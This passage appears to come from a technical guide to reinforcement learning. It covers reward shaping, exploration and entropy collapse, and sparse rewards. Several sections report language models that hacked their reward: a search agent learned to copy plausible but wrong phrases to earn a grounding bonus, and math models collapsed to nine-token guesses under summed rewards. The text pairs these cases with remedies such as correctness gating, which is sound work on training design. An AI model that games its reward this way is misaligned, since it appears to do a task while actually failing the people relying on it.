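If the agent discounts rewards at $\gamma = 0.99$ but the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the bonus formula, the discounted bonuses for the first lap add up to $3 + 0.99 \cdot 3 - 0.99^2 \cdot 6 \approx 0.09$ instead of zero, so the agent again gains a small net bonus by circling.

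### What happens when the episode ends

The cancellation fails if the last state has a nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has no reward but a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the first is worth $1{,}000\gamma$ with shaping and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

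Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time runs out. That state can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. Cancelling only the final move's bonus would not be enough, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

The same rule explains when a designer can safely add a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding $c$ per step is equivalent to giving every state the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. If the potential is zero at the end, the last step must add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$. For $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that final bonus is 10, the discounted value of receiving 0.1 forever. Every episode's discounted return then rises by 10,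 however long the episode lasts. Without the larger final bonus, adding a constant can change the best policy, as it did for the agents that delayed or hurried the end of an episode.

### The same optimum, but not always sooner

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. Klassen notes that shaping lowers both $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, for any policy $\pi$. The advantage, which is the difference between them, therefore does not change. An agent with perfect value estimates would gain nothing from the bonus, but an agent that has just started learning can gain a lot, because the potential stands in for values it has not learned yet. Ng, Harada and Russell found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

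Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with its estimates raised by $\Phi(s)$. So whether the bonus helps depends on the estimates the agent would otherwise have started with.

Müller and Kudenko tested this with what should be the best possible potential, the optimal value $V^*(s)$. The shaped reward is then zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

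The first update causes this. If every estimate starts at $Q_0$, trying an action raises its estimate only when the shaped reward is above $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $Q_0 = -1$, that threshold is −0.05. Over most of the grid, a step in the wrong direction loses less than 0.05, so the agent raises its estimate for whichever action it tries first and keeps repeating it. With $Q_0 = 1$, the threshold is 0.05, so trying even an optimal action lowers its estimate, and the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times, before the best one stands out.

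Müller and Kudenko's solution is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This shifts the reward of every ordinary step by some amount $b$. If an ordinary step pays $r$, the choice

$$b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$$

moves the threshold to zero. In a grid that paid only at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with this value of $b$, out of those tested for each starting estimate.

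The correction can backfire when the agent loses 1 point of reward at every step. With $Q_0 = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, it lowers all the ordinary potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a spot where an earlier episode had run out of time. The problem did not appear in Mountain Car, where a DQN agent has to rock a car out of a valley and also loses 1 point per step. A shift of 1, close to the value the formula gives, produced the most reliable results there.

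Long tasks add a further difficulty. Suppose a walk takes 200 steps and the potential is the number of steps completed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus for one more correct step is

$$0.99(\Phi + 1) - \Phi = 0.99 - 0.01\Phi,$$

which is negative for the second half of the walk. Standing still would earn even less, so an agent with accurate estimates still prefers to walk. But a beginner whose estimates start at zero sees the correct step as a loss. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that the gain from each step keeps pace with the potential already reached.

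Under GRPO in its basic form, where each rollout gets a single score, a potential-based bonus has no effect. All the attempts in a group start from the same question, so the bonus adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Potentials also can't make a model prefer short answers or fewer searches, because they leave the best behaviour unchanged and such preferences are meant to change it. Designers who want these preferences need another way to stop the model from pursuing the bonus instead of the task.

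### A search agent that scored well and answered badly

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was a weighted sum whose main part was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The model also received a bonus for *grounding*, meaning that the words of its answer appeared in the passages it had found, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

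The sum worked at first. By step 500 the model answered about 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9 percent. The model was making about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88 percent. At step 1,302 its outputs became too long and the run collapsed.

Verma concludes that the model had learned to look like a good researcher. It could collect the grounding bonus by searching once and copying a plausible phrase from a passage, even if the phrase was wrong. Verma first suspected the limit on output length and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The length limit is therefore an unlikely cause, but this does not prove that the summed reward caused the collapse. In a later comparison, a model trained on an ungated sum got worse without collapsing, so the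 sum explains the falling accuracy better than it explains the sudden collapse.

The replacement is a *correctness-gated* reward, in which the extra components count only to the extent that the answer is right:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $B$ is the grounding bonus minus the penalties. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 at $F_1 = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer can no longer gain anything by being well grounded. But the penalties still need a limit, because a perfect answer scores below zero, and so below a wrong one, if $B$ is less than about −1.37.

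A smooth gate is useful because it distinguishes between partly correct answers, which a gate that opens only for perfect answers would treat alike. Verma argues for a smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward.

Verma's comparisons favour the gate, but they don't show how much it helps. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not resolved the difference. Removing the extra reward components altogether didn't work either, as a model trained on F1 alone made more and more useless searches and then collapsed.

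### Adding rewards or multiplying them

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining rewards under more controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1. The table gives the combined reward for three kinds of answer, then the share of held-out problems that the trained model solved within four attempts and its average answer length. A long wrong answer always earned 0.

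| Rule | Wrong, short | Correct, long | Correct, short | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Correctness gate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 58.1% | 175 |

With the equal sum, a wrong guess of a few tokens earned as much as a long, correct solution and was far easier to produce. The model ended up giving answers without reasoning. Li and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model of GRPO that uses expected updates. In their model, one action always earns the bonus, another aims for correctness and sometimes fails, and a third earns nothing. Whatever the starting probabilities, the bonus action eventually takes over. In one simulation, the correctness-seeking action became more common at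 first, because both rewarded actions were displacing the unrewarded one, but the bonus action then displaced it too. Accuracy in Verma's run also rose before it fell.

Giving the bonus a small weight did not help here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and only one is short, the short answer's advantage is 2.65 whether the bonus is worth 1 or 0.1, since the smaller bonus also shrinks the standard deviation. On hard problems, a small bonus therefore trains the model to be brief as strongly as a large one does. A small weight can still work with other bonuses. When Li and colleagues instead rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5 percent of the problems, a weight of 0.1 left the 4-billion-parameter model almost unharmed but ruined a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

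It was no safer to put all the components on the same scale before adding them, which is a common precaution. Li and colleagues saw the same collapse to nine-token answers, and Verma found that the scaling weakened the influence of correctness. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that even without a collapse, adding the components can give a correct answer a negative advantage, as a length penalty can.

PyTorch's guide suggests multiplying components instead of adding them when an agent favours the easy one. The product did remove the reward for short wrong answers, but it also removed the reward for long correct ones, which were nearly all the correct answers the untrained model could produce. A short guess was occasionally right and earned 1, so the model learned to guess. The gate multiplies too, but it keeps a separate payment for correctness:

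$$R = R_{\text{correct}}\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{short}}}{1+\lambda},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the table. The model's answers were 44 percent shorter than with correctness alone, at a cost of about 5 percentage points in problems solved. On programming problems with a bonus for fast code, the gated model solved 59.5 percent, about the same as with correctness alone, while the equal sum reduced this to 35.0 percent.

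If an agent never succeeds early in training, a strict gate blocks every bonus and leaves it with nothing to learn from. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a softer gate, under which a program that passes 30 percent of its tests can earn at most 0.3 for brevity, and one that passes at least half can earn the full amount. Verma suggests leaving some components outside the gate in long tasks, such as penalties for invalid commands and repeated actions, and adding rewards for progress that the software can verify.

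If an agent that has to fill in and submit an online form earns a point for every entry, it can keep refilling the same field and never submit the form. Rewarding the change in the number of correctly completed fields avoids this, because clearing a field loses the point that refilling it earns. Without discounting, this is a potential-based bonus, provided that the agent also loses its accumulated points when the episode ends. It can guide an agent that learns from individual steps before its first successful submission, when a strict gate would still withhold the bonus.

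## When the agent stops trying different actions

In *exploration collapse*, an agent stops varying its behaviour before it has found a good way of acting, so it no longer collects the data that would lead it to a better one. This can happen even with a well-designed reward.

Low entropy alone does not prove there is a problem, because successful agents also narrow their behaviour as they learn which actions work. In the earlier example, three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that picks the best action 94 percent of the time, the middle one 5 percent and the worst 1 percent has an entropy of 0.25. A policy that picks the middle action 94 percent of the time, the worst 5 percent and the best 1 percent has the same entropy, but it has collapsed, while the first policy has almost finished learning.

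### How success lowers entropy

Suppose a softmax policy has a separate logit $z_a$ for each action $a$. For a small update, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in entropy as

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big), \qquad \Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)A(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the logits that rise most belong to actions that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a rare action gains most, entropy rises. In a choice between two actions with a reward gap of 1, one update lowers entropy by about $0.036\eta$ when the better action has a probability of 0.9, and raises it by the same amount when that probability is 0.1.

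Language models usually start in the first situation, because pretraining has already made many good answers likely. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the effect compounds, because the narrowed policy collects the data for the next update. The two-action example shows that online policy gradient can raise entropy without an explicit bonus when the better action is rare, although *ENVS* states that it cannot.

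Even when two actions are equally good, training favors the one the model already uses more. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30 percent of attempts and by method B in 10 percent, and fails in the rest. Both methods always give the right answer, so they have the same advantage, but A's logit grows three times as fast because the model uses A three times as often. With small, exact updates, by the time the model succeeds in 99 percent of attempts, it uses A in 95 percent and B in 4 percent. It has also become less likely to try B on a harder problem where A fails.

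### How clipping holds back rare actions

Under the usual 20 percent limit in PPO and GRPO, a successful action with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. An action with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it.

*Clip-Higher* raises only the upper limit. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), it is a core part of DAPO, a widely used recipe for training language models. With a limit of 28 percent, the rare action's probability can reach 0.0128 in one batch. If the action did well in every batch and its probability always rose exactly to the limit, it would reach one half in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the usual limit.

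Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, separately tested the limits on how far token probabilities can rise and fall, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent stopped the collapse and increased entropy. Letting probabilities fall by 28 percent instead of 20 produced the worst collapse, because the probabilities of rare tokens with negative advantages could fall further. Limiting decreases to 12 percent preserved some entropy.

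Removing both clipping limits kept entropy higher than the standard setting did, but entropy still fell. Clipping therefore worsens the collapse but isn't its only cause. Jin and colleagues traced most of the fall to tokens with positive advantages, as one would expect if most successful tokens were already likely. Less varied training data also lowered entropy, and making more updates per batch amplified whichever change in entropy was already under way.

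### A bell curve that narrows too soon

A robot's bell-curve policy can lose its variety in a different way. Let $f(a)$ be the expected return from applying force $a$, and let the policy draw $a$ from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient for the spread is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[f(a)] = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}[f''(a)].$$

The second derivative $f''$ is negative where the curve bends downwards, as it does at the top of every hill, however low. Training therefore reduces the spread of a policy centred on a small hill, because random movements away from the top earn less reward. Suppose a much better action lies 2.5 units from the centre. With $\sigma = 1$, the robot samples an action at least that far in that direction about once in 161 attempts, but with $\sigma = 0.5$, only about once in 3.5 million.

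Effort penalties also favour a smaller spread. A penalty of $c\,a^2$ averages $c(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so randomness increases the penalty even when the centre of the curve is at zero force. Many programs also learn a single spread per joint and use it in every state. If precise balance matters in the first few steps of a walk, the robot may lose the variety it needs for later steps it has not yet reached. A very small spread can also contribute to plasticity loss by making PPO's gradients very large.

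An entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ counters this directly. If $f$ has a constant downward curvature of $k$, the bonus and the reward balance at $\sigma = \sqrt{\beta/k}$. The designer can therefore choose $\beta$ to maintain a minimum level of variety in the actions, but the right value depends on the scale of the reward.

### Does performance use up entropy?

For language models trained without any measure to preserve entropy, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

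$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is performance on validation problems, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. The practical attraction is that early results can predict this ceiling. Suppose a model scores 30 percent at an entropy of 0.6 and 40 percent at 0.3. Solving for the constants gives $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.69$, and a predicted ceiling of about 47 percent, however long training continues.

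*The Entropy Mechanism* reports on runs with eleven models from four families. After 200 updates, roughly a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gains. The two figures are close because $e^H$ is nearly a straight line when the entropy $H$ is small.

Jin and colleagues tested whether better performance requires lower entropy. They added an entropy bonus whose weight rose whenever entropy dropped below its level before training and otherwise fell. Entropy dipped early, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, which had plateaued early. The fitted ceiling therefore applies to one training method, and a different method can exceed it.

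The relation between entropy and accuracy also varies between tasks. A strict trade-off would give a rank correlation of −1. In Jin and colleagues' runs, which all used the same base model and trained only on mathematics, the correlation was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, close to zero on MATH500 and 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

Lower entropy can improve performance, though. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, without telling it which answers are correct, and reports better reasoning. This can work when the model's most likely answer is already right. If the correct answer has a probability of 40 percent and no wrong answer has more than 20, a model that learns to always give its most likely answer reaches 100 percent accuracy on that question, but if its most likely answer is wrong, accuracy falls to zero. *Exploration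 vs Exploitation* (2025) cites similar results and treats the causal link between entropy and performance as an open question.

### Five versions of a search agent

Verma encountered exploration collapse while training the search agent whose summed reward had led it to copy plausible phrases. In the first of five versions, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's attempts at each question became more alike and earned similar rewards, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from. Learning stalled without a crash or error message.

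The next two versions added an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. When the weight was too small, entropy still collapsed, and when it was too large, the model produced incoherent text. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

The number of possible tokens makes the problem worse. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a single choice picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the action's reward. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

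| Weight of the entropy bonus | Probability of the right token, 1 wrong alternative | Probability of the right token, 150,000 wrong alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.08 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 13% |

Each wrong token is very unlikely, but together they offer so much entropy that a slightly larger bonus outweighs the reward. A much wider range of bonus weights works for a robot with a handful of actions. Verma's conclusion also applies only to fixed weights, since the adjustable bonus that Jin and colleagues used kept entropy near a target.

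Verma's fourth version used Clip-Higher, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The fifth added *Clip-Cov*, one of two methods that Cui and colleagues had proposed. For each token, it computes a product of the form

$$\big(\log \pi_i - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. A large positive product marks a token that was already likely and did better than average, which is the combination that lowers entropy. Clip-Cov removes a small share of these tokens from the update. Verma's setting removed about 2 tokens in every 10,000, so it can only matter if a few tokens cause much of the collapse. The other method, *KL-Cov*, keeps such tokens in the update but penalises changes in their probabilities.

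With Clip-Cov, entropy settled near 0.73, then drifted down towards 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750, so the slow decline in entropy did no harm there. The plot interpolates between a few logged values, so it can't establish the damped oscillation that Verma describes. The fifth version also used Clip-Higher, and a comparison run without Clip-Cov maintained its entropy too, though its accuracy fluctuated. Clip-Cov may have made learning steadier, but these runs don't show that it was necessary to prevent collapse.

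Cui and colleagues' own experiments are stronger evidence. The covariance methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one, according to *Recipe*, a guide from verl, the training library that hosts their code.

### When entropy surges instead

An agent can also lose good behaviour because its entropy rises. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text game called AlfWorld and to buy products on a simulated website called WebShop. Entropy fell at first, as the models learned to write valid commands. It then surged, subsided and surged again. During a surge, rewards often stalled or dropped, and the models repeated sentences and chose product features that were not on the page.

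Li, Im and Li trace the surges to the similarity between right and wrong attempts. Both kinds use the same commands and formatting, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less likely can make the right ones less likely too. Let $A_j$ be the advantage of attempt $j$, and let $c_j$ measure how closely its gradient aligns with the gradients of the whole group. The average log-probability of the group then changes in proportion to

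$$\sum_j A_j c_j.$$

Suppose a right attempt has an advantage of 1 and an alignment of 0.2, while a wrong one has an advantage of −1 and an alignment of 0.5. Multiplying each advantage by its alignment and adding the results gives −0.3, so the two attempts become less likely on average. The probability they lose goes to outputs that used to be rare, which raises entropy. The new attempts are more varied and interfere less with each other, so training can favour the right ones again. As the policy narrows, its attempts become similar and the cycle restarts.

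Some damage outlasts the surge, because training reinforces repeated sentences whenever the attempt still completes the task.

To reduce the interference, Li, Im and Li added a training objective that makes the network's internal activations differ between tokens from right and wrong attempts. Used with GRPO, the objective raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AlfWorld from 81.0 to 83.8 percent. A 1-billion-parameter model that had collapsed to zero on WebShop reached 79.7 percent. These gains support the explanation, but a different algorithm, GiGPO, also avoided the collapse without the extra objective, reaching 75.0 percent with the same small model.

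An entropy bonus would be a poor remedy during such a surge, since the model is already producing too many unlikely outputs. Clip-Higher could also make the surge worse, because it favours rare tokens.

### Different words, same behaviour

Entropy measures randomness in the next token or movement, while exploration depends on whether the agent tries different ways of doing the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, saw the two diverge when they trained small language models on interactive tasks. In one task, the model had to choose between two options with uncertain rewards. Early in training, it reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might mean, but later it repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the *Echo Trap*.

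Training included a small entropy bonus, but this did not prevent the trap. In some of the GRPO runs, entropy rose quickly or erratically as reasoning became repetitive, whereas it fell steadily during healthy learning. The spread of rewards was often a better warning sign than entropy. When a model was trained with PPO to cross a slippery frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards, which made up half of the rollouts, avoided this collapse.

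*RAGEN-2* (2026) explains how reasoning can be random and repetitive at once. Let $X$ be everything the model has seen and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. The total variety of its reasoning splits into two parts,

$$H(Z) = H(Z \mid X) + I(X;Z).$$

The first part, $H(Z \mid X)$, measures the variety among answers to the same input. The second, the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. If a model ignores its input and picks one of eight stock paragraphs at random, $H(Z \mid X) = \ln 8 = 2.08$ and the mutual information is zero. A model that writes a different, fixed plan for each of eight equally common tasks has the same total, but all of it is mutual information. An entropy bonus would favour the first model because its answers to the same input vary more.

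Measuring actions instead of words removes some of this confusion. *ENVS* samples eight actions from the same computer screen state and groups them by type and position. A model that varies the wording of its reasoning but always clicks the same button scores zero.

Token entropy can still be informative. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that it was higher at words such as "because" and "however", where an argument can change direction, and when models checked or corrected their own work. Adding randomness at those points may lead to a new solution, but adding it to the spelling of a command will mostly produce errors.

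### Random actions that teach the agent nothing

A Q-learning agent's occasional random actions are called *epsilon-greedy* exploration. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this exploration failed. The agent controlled a genetic algorithm, a search program that mutates and combines candidate solutions. The program had to find a hidden string of bits (the OneMax problem), and at each step the agent chose how many candidates to generate. The agent earned a point for each newly correct bit and lost a point for each candidate tested.

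The agent learned to generate the smallest number of candidates in every situation, although larger numbers help near the end, when improvements are rare. Raising the share of random actions from 20 to as much as 50 percent hardly helped. With the original reward and 100 bits, at most a tenth of the saved policies came close to a good reference policy. The agent had begun with 10,000 random steps, so it had plenty of experience with the other choices but still failed to learn their long-term value.

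*Reward shifting*, which subtracts a constant from every reward, worked much better. It makes untried choices look more attractive, as step penalties did for the agent crossing a row of cells. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a follow-up, set the constant automatically from early rewards. The table shows the average number of tests per bit that the best learned policies needed, so lower is better.

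| Training method | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| 3 added to every reward | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.61 |
| Automatic constant subtracted | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Original reward, no discounting | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Near-optimal policy | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

Removing the discount fixed most of the original failure without any shift, although Nguyen, Le and colleagues attribute that failure to under-exploration. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little, and a good run on 100 bits takes about 150 steps. The agent therefore failed partly because discounting made it undervalue what it had already tried.

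The shift may also help for a reason unrelated to exploration. The penalty in tests is about 2 points for a step with the smallest setting and about 8 for a step with a setting of 4. Subtracting another 5 points from each step raises these penalties to about 7 and 13, so the larger one falls from about four times the smaller to less than twice. Because the episode ends when the program finds the string, the shift also rewards finishing in fewer steps.

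More randomness did not help PPO either. Entropy bonuses with weights from 0.05 to 1 made its policies more varied, but the policies kept fluctuating and had not converged to a good one after 2 million steps.

### Losing track of promising places

In games with rare rewards, random actions are often useful only after the agent has reached the right place. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes *derailment*, one of two ways an agent loses such places. Derailment happens when the randomness meant for exploring disrupts the journey to the place where exploration should start, and more randomness makes it worse. If a route takes 100 exact steps and each step has a 10 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt, the agent gets there about once in 37,600 attempts.

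The second, *detachment*, can happen even when the agent receives a *novelty reward*, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple version is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. Suppose a maze has two long corridors, and the agent explores half of the first before wandering into the second. By the time it finishes the second, it has used up the bonus in the explored half of the first and may have forgotten how to walk through it, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored half.

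Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached and the route to each. The agent picks a promising state, returns to it without exploring on the way, and only then takes random actions. In the simplest version, it returns by restoring a saved state of the game, and a later stage trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably. On Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary agents score close to zero, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge. The random actions were ordinary, so the improvement came from where the agent took them.

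Novelty rewards are easier to use when the environment can't be returned to a saved state, as with a physical robot. They also direct the agent towards new situations, whereas an entropy bonus rewards randomness everywhere. But Berseth's experiments with novelty rewards showed that an agent can find new behaviour without learning it.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In long tasks, a small loss of entropy at each choice can greatly reduce the variety across attempts. Suppose an agent makes 75 choices and picks its most likely option with probability 0.9 each time. It picks that option all 75 times in only 0.04 percent of attempts. If the probability rises to 0.99, it does so in 47 percent of attempts.

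Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Their method checks for a sharp drop in entropy while the average score for correct answers stays flat. If this continues over several checks, the method restores the policy and optimiser state from a checkpoint saved before the drop, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

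An agent that has reached the best possible score can trigger the same alarm, because its score is flat and its entropy may still be falling. The results after a restart help distinguish this case from a stall. In the published run, training resumed from step 20, entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the validation score was higher than in the original continuation, so the original run had stalled below what the model could achieve.

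The experiment does not show which change helped, because Tai and colleagues raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate by a quarter together, in a single restarted run. Resuming with the old settings would have shown how much of the improvement came from new random samples alone. The final validation score of 42.3 percent came from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool calls. The formal benchmark allowed 50 and gave 35.7 percent.

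Going back to an earlier checkpoint has a clear advantage over adding an entropy bonus after the collapse, because the checkpoint may still contain skills and strategies whose probabilities have since fallen close to zero. A bonus makes the current policy more random, but it can't quickly restore them. Going back can't supply a strategy that the agent had never found, and it discards all the progress made since the checkpoint. Redoing that work is slow when each step of this training needed about 25 minutes just to collect its rollouts.

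## When every attempt earns the same reward

An agent can keep varying its actions and still learn nothing if everything it tries earns the same reward. The usual cause is a *sparse reward*, one the agent receives only rarely, such as a single point for finishing a long task. Suppose the walking robot must take 50 correct steps and gets each one right with probability 0.9. It finishes with probability

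$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.0052,$$

or about once in 194 attempts. The other 193 attempts all earn zero, although one may have ended at step 3 and another at step 49.

The same multiplication speeds up later progress. If the robot gets each step right with probability 0.92, it finishes once in 65 attempts, and at 0.95 it finishes once in 13. Progress is hardest at the beginning because the robot needs successes to improve but rarely succeeds until it has improved. Its learning curve may therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly, and it's impossible to tell from the flat part how close the rise is.

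### Stepping stones in Craftax

The survival game Craftax shows how an agent can get past this stage. The player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and descends through a dungeon to a final boss on level 8. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game and a simpler version, Craftax-Classic. PPO averaged 90 percent of the optimal reward on Craftax-Classic in a run of a billion steps. The full game has 67 achievements, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. The agent earns a reward only the first time it unlocks an achievement in an episode, so it can't earn more by repeating an easy one.

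Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, measured what an agent can achieve by chance. An untrained network, which picks its actions almost uniformly at random, played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. Waking up, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe were easy to discover this way. The network placed a stone in about 1 percent of episodes, entered the dungeon in 0.4 percent, and never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

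Cornelisse concludes that those 53 require some learning. That is surely right for most of them, but a random agent might unlock some by luck, too rarely to show up in 1,000 episodes. An achievement that a random agent unlocks once in 2,000 episodes has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000, and a long training run contains far more episodes than that.

After the first updates, progress depends on *reachability*, which is how likely the updated policy is to unlock new achievements by chance. Cornelisse takes this idea from Weltevrede (2025). Suppose a game has five consecutive stages, and the agent at first passes each with probability 0.1. If only the last stage gives a reward, the agent earns it on average once in 100,000 attempts. If every stage gives a reward, the agent can first learn to pass the early ones. Once it passes each of the first four with probability 0.9, it completes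 the fifth with probability $0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066$, or about once in 15 attempts.

Cornelisse's agent started with no prior knowledge of the game. It learned to craft armour and cast fireballs, reached level 6 and earned 162 points, 71 percent of the maximum. It was trained with PPO for 20 billion steps, using a network of 14 million weights that included an LSTM, a component for remembering earlier observations. Rewards for graded achievements probably made this possible, since an agent acting at random would have had nothing to learn from if only beating the final boss earned a reward. The score doesn't show how much the LSTM and the length of the run each contributed.

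An agent in a complex game can also plateau when its attempts earn very different rewards. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots whose performance levelled off while their gradients and policy changes remained large. When the researchers forced the policy changes to be smaller, the agents resumed learning from the same checkpoint, so they had not lacked a learning signal. Running more copies of the environment at once also ended such plateaus. More copies would also help an agent that rarely succeeds, so an improvement after adding them doesn't show what caused the plateau.

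### Why equal rewards cancel out

For GRPO, the proof takes two lines. If all $G$ attempts earn the same reward $r$, then

$$\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{Gr}{G} = r,$$

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r - r}{0 + \delta} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Such a set of attempts is a *zero-variance group*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 or 0, the chance of a zero-variance group is

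$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For a group of eight attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, the chance that all earn the same reward is 66 percent at $p = 0.05$, 0.8 percent at $p = 0.5$ and 66 percent again at $p = 0.95$. Most groups therefore give no learning signal early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds, or late in training, when it rarely fails. By the late stage the agent has little left to learn on that task, but it still spends time on the attempts.

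Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. A model that solves each problem half the time almost always produces mixed groups. A model that solves half the problems with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05 has the same average accuracy, but two thirds of its groups give no signal. As a model loses entropy, its attempts at each problem become alike, which pushes it towards the second pattern.

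Larger groups help less than one might expect. At $p = 0.05$, a group of 64 attempts contains both successes and failures 96 percent of the time. Splitting the same 64 attempts into eight groups of eight would give 2.7 groups with both, on average. The expected number of successes is the same either way, and a larger group mainly ensures that each success has failures to compare with.

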